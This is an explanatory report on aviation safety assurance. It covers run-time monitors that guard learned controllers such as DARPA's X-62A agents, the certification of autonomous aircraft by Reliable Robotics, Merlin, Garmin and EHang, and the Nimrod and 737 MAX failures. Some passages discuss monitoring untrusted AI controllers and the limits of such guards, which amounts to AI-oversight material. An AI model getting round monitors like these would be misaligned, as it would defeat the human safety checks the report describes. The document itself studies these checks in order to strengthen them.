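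The complex function does not have to meet DO-178C or a similar standard, although ASTM warns against using run-time assurance to make up for poor design. A safety assessment establishes how much harm a failure of the complex function could do, and this determines the assurance level of the trusted parts that guard against it. If a network's failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function need roughly the evidence that developers could not produce for the network.

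In an example about ground collision avoidance, ASTM classes the pilot as the untrusted function. A pilot's licence is evidence of competence, but it does not cover every way a person can fail.

When a system has several recovery functions, they may conflict. Suppose a drone is about to hit the ground and also to leave its permitted area. In one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the system deals with the most critical danger first, so it might climb away from the ground even if that means leaving the area. ASTM requires a priority scheme for such cases, but the designer has to decide which violation is worse.

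### Learned agents in a fighter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested learned controllers with this kind of protection in its Air Combat Evolution programme. It used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 heavily modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA (2023) reports that three companies and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied different AI agents. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

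The agents controlled the aircraft's flight path in mock dogfights. In September 2023 they flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, progressing from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose encounters. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

The agents had two layers of protection. The Air Current describes the first, a set of automatic "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits defining the aircraft's safe operating envelope. As the aircraft nears a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The second was the safety pilots, who could disconnect the AI at any time.

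FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the agents daily, updating the software overnight and flying it the next morning. They changed over 100,000 lines of software during the programme. The safety argument for the X-62A still held after daily changes because it relied on parts that stayed the same, including the safety trips, which the Air Force had proven in the late 1990s. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every flight was therefore "low risk", by which he meant no riskier than normal F-16 flying. The landing network in the previous section, by contrast, would need new accuracy tests after each round of training.

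Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Kohler does not say how often the automatic trips intervened, and 21 flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. The trips also protected the aircraft's own operating envelope, so keeping it clear of the other fighter probably depended more on the agents, the gradual build-up and the pilots. Each trip ended by handing the aircraft to a person, so the tests do not show that the arrangement would work with nobody aboard.

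Later tests kept the same approach. In April 2026 an AI agent using live data from an infrared sensor intercepted a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. A parallel programme tested additional rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. The Aviationist (2026) reports that pilots could again disconnect the AI in that year's tests of missile-evasion software.

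### Who checks the checker?

Critics can object that run-time assurance only moves the problem. Instead of proving that the network is safe, someone has to prove that the monitor detects danger, the sensors are accurate and the recovery works. Hobbs and colleagues raise the same question and note that adding monitors to check other monitors could go on forever. Each added part also costs money, can fail and gives an attacker another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would do the job.

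Engineers reply that the trusted parts are much easier to verify than the function they guard. Auto GCAS has to predict one manoeuvre and compare the result with a map, but it does not have to understand air combat. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but argues that the surrounding design can prevent this from affecting safety. Ideally, engineers would prove this with formal methods. Input checks partly address the sensor problem. For example, they must prevent a failed navigation unit from causing Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

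The reply is convincing when the monitor is simpler and covers the relevant dangers. Even then, the quality of the untrusted controller matters. Suppose a monitor prevents 98% of the crashes that the controller would otherwise cause. If a pilot would fly into the ground once in 100,000 hours, the monitor reduces this to once in 5 million hours. If an unproven network would do so once in 100 hours, the aircraft would still crash once in 5,000 hours.

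Doing nothing is also acceptable for Auto GCAS when its equipment fails, because a trained pilot is usually still flying safely. If a monitor for an untested network did the same, the network would keep flying with nothing to check it. The system's designer would need a backup monitor or a way to end the flight safely, and could not simply copy the F-16's order of priorities.

### State, action and time

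Auto GCAS works because the aircraft can detect the danger by measuring a few quantities: its position, speed and attitude, and the height of the terrain. A monitor cannot protect against harm that its measurements do not capture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier run-time filters mainly check for physical dangers such as collisions. A vehicle could pass those checks and still follow a command that makes its mission impossible to complete.

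The designers also knew which action would make the aircraft safer. For an F-16 about to hit the ground, it is nearly always the same roll and pull-up, which pilots recognise from their training. Avoiding another aircraft is harder, and the related air-collision system chooses from nine manoeuvres. An aeroplane can't stop in an emergency as a car usually can, so its recovery must end in a climb or a safe circle. Anyone designing a guard for a general-purpose AI model would also need to know which action is safe, and stopping the model may not be enough if the harm has already begun.

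Finally, the monitor must detect the danger while there is still time to act. Engineers can calculate how much time there is for a falling aircraft because they know how fast it is descending and how hard it can pull up. If either figure is wrong, the system may start the recovery too late.

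## Aircraft that can fly without a pilot: what is being certified

Auto GCAS flies an F-16 for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. Several companies want to automate whole flights, and some want to take the pilot off the aircraft. The authority has to decide what each system may do, on which aircraft and under whose supervision.

Reliable Robotics and Merlin are each seeking certification for a system that can fly an aeroplane from take-off to landing. Garmin already has approval for a system that lands an aircraft in an emergency. The Chinese company EHang has a type certificate (approval of an aircraft's design) for a passenger aircraft with no pilot's seat.

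### Issue papers and software reviews

Many aviation rules assume that a pilot is on board, so a company that wants to automate the pilot's work must agree with the regulator on what it has to prove. The FAA records these agreements in issue papers, which set out a certification question, each side's position and the eventual resolution. One type, the G-1, establishes the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. Others settle the means of compliance, which are the tests and analyses that will show the design meets those rules. After the FAA closes an issue paper, the applicant must still produce the agreed evidence.

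Authorities also check software while a company is developing it. They usually do this in four reviews, called stages of involvement (SOI).

| Stage | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| SOI 1 | Plans for developing and checking the software |
| SOI 2 | Requirements, design and code |
| SOI 3 | Tests and other verification |
| SOI 4 | The finished software and any problems still open |

The reviewers examine samples of the work. In FAA practice, SOI 3 can take place when about half of the verification data is ready, so passing it doesn't necessarily mean testing is complete.

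### Reliable Robotics' Cessna Caravan

Reliable Robotics is adding its autopilot to the Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that often carries cargo with one pilot, at night or in poor visibility. Cessna's parent company has delivered more than 3,000 Caravans. The autopilot would stay on from engine start to shutdown, including taxiing, take-off and landing. The company is applying for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an already certified aircraft, so it doesn't need to have the whole aeroplane certified again.

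Reliable Robotics says that the FAA agreed to the certification basis in 2022 and accepted the certification plan in June 2023, and that the two later agreed on the tests and analyses for the navigation system and autopilot. The company also says that its chief executive, Robert Rose, repeated the main points in written testimony to Congress in late 2025. These are the applicant's statements, and they concern agreement on what evidence it would provide. By April 2026, the company was delivering that evidence.

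The first certified version would keep a pilot in the cockpit to supervise the system through a touchscreen. In an October interview, reported in the Italian news agency AGI's *Gli ex ingegneri di SpaceX che sviluppano gli aerei senza pilota* (2026), Rose said he expected approval of this version in 18 to 24 months, or between April and October 2028, and approval for flights with nobody aboard to take at least three years. The FAA has not confirmed either timeline, and earlier forecasts were too optimistic. When the FAA accepted the certification basis, AIN reported that the certificate should follow the next year.

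Reliable Robotics has already flown a Caravan with nobody aboard. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* describes a 12-minute flight from Hollister, California, in November 2023. A remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away, and observers on the ground watched the sky.

In October 2026, a Caravan flew at Albuquerque International Sunport, New Mexico's largest commercial airport, while a remote pilot supervised from Mountain View, California. The airport handles both military and civilian traffic in controlled airspace (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). The FAA's announcement left unclear whether anyone was in the cockpit, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, but AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that a safety pilot was on board. The airport is busier than Hollister,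 where the company had flown without a safety pilot.

The Albuquerque flight was part of a federal trial programme in which companies fly real missions before their aircraft are certified. The FAA will use the results to write rules. Taking part does not mean the FAA has found an aircraft safe enough for ordinary service.

### What a remote pilot has to replace

A certificate for the autopilot alone would not allow the Caravan to fly without a pilot. Reliable Robotics told Congress that one part of the FAA certifies equipment such as flight computers and actuators. The parts responsible for air traffic control and flight operations must also be involved before remotely piloted aircraft can use controlled airspace. The proposed Part 108 rule would not solve this, because it covers much lighter drones flying at low altitude.

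The company is also developing a radar to detect other aircraft and combining it with ACAS X, the collision-avoidance family described earlier. The radar matters because only 71% of aircraft registered in the United States have properly working ADS-B Out equipment, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, according to a Government Accountability Office figure in the testimony. That leaves about 65,000 aircraft without it. The company expects the radar to be certified by the end of 2027.

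Collision avoidance is harder near an airport than in cruising flight because aircraft routinely pass close to one another as they land and take off. A system that warned about every such pass would be of little use. In tests around Hollister for the FAA, Reliable Robotics found that ACAS X behaved differently near the airport than it did en route. The company describes its system in those tests as giving a remote pilot alerts and guidance, but when announcing the Albuquerque project it wrote that the system resolves traffic conflicts autonomously. The safety assessment must include the delay and possible loss of the radio link if the remote pilot has to respond, while the software needs stronger evidence if the aircraft responds by itself.

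### No machine learning on the aircraft

Rose told NBAA, the American business aviation association, "We don't use AI on the airplane." He said the company uses working algorithms that will meet the FAA's existing standards. The collision-avoidance system fits this description if it uses the standard ACAS X score table rather than neural networks.

Rose did not, however, rule out using machine learning on the ground to help design conventional algorithms, a practice that NBAA describes. He also joked that people call an algorithm AI only until it works, so his definition may be narrower than a regulator's. The company previously worked with Daedalean, the machine-learning firm behind the landing and traffic-detection systems described earlier. AIN reported that Daedalean was helping it certify its flight automation, but that partnership does not show that the current system contains a neural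 network.

Conventional code probably gives the company an easier route to certification. In the FAA's scheme for small aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition on a single-engine aeroplane heavier than 6,000 pounds may occur at most once in 100 million flight hours. Software that could cause one typically has to meet level B. The first version of ED-324, the draft standard for learned functions, only goes up to level C, which is less strict.

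Rose gives the same figure of one failure in 100 million hours and contrasts it with a prototype that might fail on one mission in 100. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 million failure-free hours to support the certification target with flight testing alone. Rose said on the podcast The Vertical Space that thousands of flight hours or many automatic landings do not make a safety argument.

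Rose told NBAA that the company's autopilot itself keeps the aircraft within its limits and rejects any flight plan that would take it into terrain. The X-62A's engineers instead relied on a monitor around an untrusted controller, so the evidence for the autopilot has to be much stronger than the evidence for the X-62A's learned agents.

### Merlin Pilot in New Zealand

Merlin, a Boston company, is developing a system called Merlin Pilot that it hopes to install on many types of aircraft. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority leads the certification, and the FAA takes part so it can consider accepting the result in the United States.

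In August 2026 Merlin's autonomous flight system passed SOI 3 for two components, the flight control computer and the automated communication system. The flight control computer directs the aircraft's path (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*). The communication system interprets spoken instructions from air traffic controllers, composes replies, and turns instructions about heading, altitude and speed into commands for the flight control computer. Merlin had completed SOI 1 in 2023 and SOI 2 for the flight control computer in October 2025.

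The communication system processes language with machine learning, which DO-178C alone cannot assure. Merlin and the authority addressed this in a separate issue paper. Merlin (2026) says the two have agreed on the certification approach and on the evidence needed to show that the learned functions are safe and work as intended. Learning assurance has a similar purpose, but Merlin has not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

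Testing each component separately would not provide enough evidence, because one component can pass a wrong instruction to another. For example, if a controller tells the aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet and the communication system interprets this as 3,000, the flight control computer would fly the aircraft smoothly down to 3,000 feet. The computer would meet all its own requirements, but the aircraft might be too close to a mountain.

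Ordinary radio procedure could catch this error. Pilots repeat important instructions back to the controller, who corrects any mistakes. If the system replied "3,000 feet", the controller might notice. The check would fail if the system said "5,000" but sent "3,000" to the flight control computer, or if the controller missed the mistake. Conventional software could also compare the commanded altitude with a terrain map. Merlin's announcement does not describe the company's own safeguards.

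The announcement also omits the error rate of the language processing, the range of accents and radio noise in its tests, and the assurance level of either component. It does not make clear whether the first approved version would need a pilot aboard. The programme aims for autonomous flight from take-off to touchdown, but Ryan points out that passing SOI 3 is not final certification.

Later that month, Merlin received a design organisation certificate from the New Zealand authority. AVweb reports that it lets qualified Merlin engineers approve certain design changes, within a scope that the company and the authority agree on for each project. The certificate approves the company as an engineering organisation, but not Merlin Pilot or any aircraft that uses it.

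### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland is already in service, but only for emergencies. The FAA first certified it in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button to start it. It can also start itself when it detects signs that the pilot can no longer fly.

Autoland chooses a suitable airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length. It flies there, lands, stops on the runway and shuts down the engine. On the way, it broadcasts its intentions by radio in a synthetic voice, and controllers can clear other aircraft out of its path. Unlike Merlin's system, it does not have to interpret their replies. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it.

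The safety argument is easier because the system is meant to take over only when the pilot cannot fly. Suppose pilots become unable to fly once in a million flight hours, and the automatic landing then fails once in 100 attempts. If the two events are independent, they will occur together about once in 100 million hours. These figures are illustrative, not Garmin's. A failure rate that would be unacceptable on every flight could therefore be tolerable in an emergency function. However, the events may not be independent, because a fault that incapacitates the pilot could also damage equipment the system needs. Designers must also make sure the system rarely takes over from a healthy pilot.

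Autoland was first used in a real emergency, from activation to landing, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland engaged automatically. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The operator said that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained able to fly, but chose to let the system continue. The landing showed that Autoland could complete its task outside a test, but the pilots could have taken over, and one success is little evidence about the failure rate.

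### EHang's EH216-S

EHang's EH216-S is a small electric aircraft with 16 propellers, two passenger seats and no cockpit controls. It flies along a preset route while staff on the ground supervise it. EHang calls it autonomous, but following a preset route does not require the aircraft to learn or to make broad decisions about where to go.

China's civil aviation authority, the CAAC, had no established rules for such an aircraft, so in February 2022 it adopted special conditions for the design. These included requirements for the aircraft's structure and propulsion, and for the data link and ground control station, which perform some of the functions of a cockpit on an ordinary aircraft. The CAAC issued the type certificate in October 2023.

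The type certificate did not permit EHang to sell flights across a city. The CAAC certified the first production aircraft as airworthy in December 2023 and approved the company's production system in April 2024. In March 2025, 17 months after approving the design, it issued operating certificates to an EHang subsidiary and to a company in Hefei. EHang said it planned to begin with sightseeing flights from particular sites in Guangzhou and Hefei.

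A short preset route leaves out much of what an airline pilot has to handle. The operator can survey the obstacles, choose places for an emergency landing and cancel the flight in bad weather. A safe record on such routes would be useful evidence for similar routes, but weaker evidence for an air taxi that flies between any two points in a crowded city.

### How far the programmes follow a pattern

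| | Reliable Robotics | Merlin Pilot | Garmin Autoland | EHang EH216-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main function | Fly a cargo aircraft from taxi to landing | Fly the aircraft and talk to controllers | Land in an emergency | Carry passengers on preset routes |
| Learned part | None on the aircraft, according to the company | Language processing | None apparent | None apparent |
| Supervisor | Pilot aboard at first, remote pilot later | Not stated in the August announcement | None required during the landing | Staff on the ground |
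| Accepted so far | Plans and means of compliance, according to the company | Two components through SOI 3, and the evidence required for language processing | Certified for use on specific aircraft | Design, production and two operators |
| Still to come | Compliance evidence and approval for remote operation | Remaining evidence and final certification | Separate approval for each further aircraft type | Approval for wider operations |

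Three of the four programmes divide the pilot's work into functions that an authority can assess separately. In the fourth, EHang's, the CAAC assessed a complete aircraft that never had a pilot. Limits on where and how the aircraft flies kept the task simple.

Only Merlin has publicly identified a learned function in the system it is certifying, so the four cases can't show that companies generally limit machine learning to parts whose errors something else can catch. They do suggest that a company can automate much of flying without machine learning. Merlin's use of it for language processing is understandable, because it is hard to write explicit rules for every accent and every way of phrasing an instruction.

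The early approvals cover limited uses. Garmin's system operates only in an emergency, EHang's aircraft follows a preset route, and Reliable Robotics plans to begin with a pilot in the cockpit. Other companies have flown demonstrations. AIN reports that Elroy Air's cargo aircraft flew uncrewed in Louisiana in August 2026, and that Joby flew an autonomous Caravan across the United States with a safety pilot. Neither demonstration certifies the aircraft for routine use.

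All four programmes depend on a task that engineers can describe before the flight. They know the aircraft's range and performance and the position of the runway or landing site, and a controller's instruction is usually a heading, an altitude or a speed. If the company later removes the onboard pilot or adds a more complicated route, the authority can identify what has changed and ask for new evidence about it.

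## Two approvals that failed: the Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX were flown by trained crews, not autonomously, and both had passed the kinds of approval described so far. The Nimrod had a safety case, and the MAX had a certificate based on compliance with prescribed rules. In each case, the people responsible approved an aircraft with a fatal fault. One Nimrod crash killed 14 people in 2006, and two MAX crashes killed 346 in 2018 and 2019.

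### The fire hazard on Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan, caught fire and exploded. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a bay beside one of the tanks. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) explains that the pipe, a cross-feed duct, carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could restart an engine in flight. The duct ran through the bottom of the bay, where leaking fuel could collect, and the bay had no fire suppression system. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling. He traced the danger to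 three design decisions: the original duct in about 1969, an addition to the hot-air system in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The safety case should have exposed this combination. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

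BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, later told the inquest that the assessment had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that the grade should have been higher.

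The analysts had therefore listed the fatal hazard, but nobody analysed it properly. They also had a warning in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave also found that nobody was tracking trends in fuel leaks or analysing past duct failures, according to the copy of his findings in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But that record was weak evidence that the Nimrod was safe in 2005, because by then it was much older, flew more demanding operations, and had refuelling equipment that it had lacked for its first 20 years.

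### From safety cases to risk cases

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised military safety cases in general for arguing that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. Consultants often wrote them without having seen the aircraft. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the argument was right. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, the crews and engineers had no part in the Nimrod safety case, and very few knew it existed.

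He also warned about Goal Structuring Notation, the diagrams NASA's researchers recommended for drones. The top box usually states that the system is safe, which can tempt the author to make everything below it support that claim. Some diagrams were yards long, and their complexity gave readers false comfort. Lord Cullen had found several of the same faults in railway safety cases during his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash.

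Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in them. Their main claim should be that the risks are under control, and they should identify where the risks are not. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement on the government's response (Haddon-Cave 2009, *Nimrod Review*). The British military's later manual (MAA, *MASSC Issue 3*) has a chapter on safety-case pitfalls, and the nuclear regulator ONR lists the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case in its guide for inspectors.

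### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, thinks the trouble starts with the aim of a safety case, which she defines in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) as an argument for why a system is safe. People writing such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A regulator who reads it may then adopt the author's way of thinking. In her testimony to the US Senate, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2011), she used the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

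Leveson would have engineers start from the opposite question: how could this system cause harm? Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the system as a set of controllers, people included, with the commands each can give and the information each receives.
3. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
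4. They look for ways each dangerous case could come about, and change the design to prevent or control it.

In step 3, analysts studying an automatic trim function would ask when a nose-down command would be dangerous, and one answer is when the nose is already low. In step 4, they would ask why the computer might issue the command anyway, and a faulty sensor would be one of the first answers. They never have to show that the function is safe. The analysis can still fail if they leave out a hazard or dismiss one as unlikely, though the Nimrod's analysts had at least listed H73.

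### Replies and evidence

Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop offshore safety regulation in Britain and Australia, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger, but says the remedy is a strong regulator who challenges the safety case, and that mature regimes already have one. He argues that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that a company will be safe if it follows them. He also objects that Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, and that she gave no source for her statement that accident rates were much higher in some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil.

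Leveson cited American nuclear submarines as a success for prescriptive rules. Wilkinson finds the comparison weak because one organisation runs the submarines as a fairly uniform fleet, whereas oil companies run many kinds of platform, often with unique designs. This objection probably also applies to new kinds of aircraft, for which authorities have not yet written detailed rules.

Other practitioners deny that wanting a particular answer is the same as bias. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, writes from experience that an author starts out intending to argue that a system is safe but can claim only what the evidence supports. In another mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if this bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf didn't suffer from it too.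 Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, disagrees, citing research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

There is very little evidence that could settle the dispute. Major accidents are rare, and researchers cannot easily separate the effect of a safety case from the effects of everything else a company does. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety-case regulations improved how organisations identified and controlled hazards. Some had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits were worth the cost. Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, which are weaker evidence than a fall in accidents.

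Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject some criticisms of safety cases, including the idea that companies only ever write them at the end of development, but they find the worry about confirmation bias credible. They add that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work either. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of putting a number on confidence would give trustworthy results in practice, because researchers usually support their methods with an example instead of an experiment. The best-supported conclusion is that writing a safety case can make people examine hazards they had neglected, but only if they are willing to find some.

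### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner that first flew in 1967. It had larger engines, mounted further forward, and an automatic trim function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Trim sets the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to hold the nose up or down without constant effort from the pilot.

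Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Mechanics had recently fitted a repaired angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its readings were about 21 degrees too high. They falsely indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wing loses lift, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had encountered the same fault and switched off the electric trim.

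Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. One sensor's readings jumped soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. These pilots did switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel far enough. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of December 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed about MCAS's role, but said the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

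### MCAS through the eight steps

The account below draws on the 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), the NTSB's 2019 safety recommendations, and a 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee. It also draws on the 2019 Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), in which specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities examined the certification.

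1. **Environment.** Boeing knew that the new engines would produce extra lift at a high angle of attack. Its model of the surroundings also included the pilots. It assumed that a crew would recognise unwanted nose-down trim as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and respond within about four seconds. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crews did not know that it existed.

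2. **System requirements.** Pilots must have to pull harder on the control column as an aircraft approaches a stall, and MCAS moved the stabiliser to preserve this feel. The first version acted only in sharp high-speed turns. It required both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. A control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so the limit rose to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition.

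3. **Hazard analysis.** Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic. In its simulator tests, the stabiliser moved by itself, but Boeing did not reproduce the sensor failure that could cause this. The NTSB pointed out that the pilots in those tests therefore did not face the other effects of a failed sensor, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

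4. **Safety requirements.** No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, so a catastrophic grade would have ruled out reliance on one sensor. The major grade did not. The KNKT found that, under Boeing's assumptions about the pilots, a single sensor met the certification requirements.

5. **Requirements validation.** The change of 2016 should have sent the engineers back to the hazard analysis. Boeing judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, because it expected the pilots to restore the trim each time. In 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, but the design kept the weakness.

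6. **System specification.** The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. An activation could last more than nine seconds. The pilot could stop it with the trim switch, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. If the pilot only partly corrected each movement, the movements added up.

7. **Verification.** MCAS behaved as specified on both flights. It received a false reading and responded as its designers had intended for a true one.

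8. **Overall argument.** The JATR found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function. The descriptions were spread over many documents, and Boeing had not updated some of them after the function changed.

The FAA allows manufacturers to count on a crew's response to a recognisable warning. The fault in step 3 started when Boeing did so without testing the situation in which the pilots would have to respond.

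### Delegation to Boeing

American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's own employees to make some certification findings on its behalf. Boeing had a large unit of these employees, and the FAA eventually delegated to that unit the approval of the safety assessment that included MCAS. The JATR concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was not involved enough to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

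The JATR also believed that FAA engineers would probably have required an issue paper if they had understood MCAS. The system used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the controls felt. The reviewers thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots move with the control column.

Boeing caused some of the FAA's ignorance. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. The MAX also complicates the answer to Ladkin's question, because the engineers who approved it worked under prescribed rules, without a safety case in the British sense, and still accepted the assumptions that made the design look safe.

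### Grounding and redesign

After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the runaway-stabiliser procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, after most other large authorities had done so.

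| | First design | As certified | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One angle-of-attack sensor and g-force | One angle-of-attack sensor | Both angle-of-attack sensors |
| If the sensors disagree | No comparison | No comparison | MCAS switches off above a 5.5-degree difference |
| Limit on movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees per activation, with repeats | One activation per event, which the pilots can always overcome with the control column |

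The FAA also required simulator training for pilots, revised emergency procedures, a working alert for disagreement between the sensors, and more separation between some trim wires. It lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, and EASA followed in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX in January 2023. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems to the FAA.

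The two-sensor comparison, which resembles the altitude-hold design in the opening section, was ordinary engineering. Boeing could have included it from the start if it had graded the hazard correctly.

### Did verification fail?

The MCAS crashes fit Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that modern aircraft failures all come from flaws in requirements validation and that no accident has come from flaws in verification. More tests of the code against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

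The MAX also had one failure of verification, in which the product did not meet its stated requirement. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every aircraft when the two sensors disagreed. The delivered software showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional display, and Boeing discovered the error in 2017, after deliveries had begun. The KNKT listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, although MCAS was the far more important cause. The alert might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor after the previous flight.

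The Nimrod is a less direct test because it was an old design and its fatal fault was in pipes and ducts. It supports the broader view that safety work breaks down in hazard analysis. But the analysts had identified the hazard, and the failure was that it was left open, graded wrongly and signed off. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by saying that organisational failures may lie behind the technical ones.

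Malaysia Airlines Flight 124 is a stronger candidate for a counterexample. When the Boeing 777 left Perth on 1 August 2005, one accelerometer in its navigation unit had been broken since 2001, and the unit was supposed to ignore it. When a second accelerometer failed, a software error let the unit use data from the first one again. The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158 and the stall warning sounded. The crew regained control and returned to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the original testing and certification had not detected the error.

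The flight counts against the broader statement that all modern failures come from requirements, though it does not contradict the claim about accidents, because nobody was hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that the requirements should have covered a second failure after a restart. But almost any software error can be described as a missing requirement, so if they accept that defence every time, no accident could count against their claim.

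## Safety cases for frontier AI: the argument that a model is not capable enough to do harm

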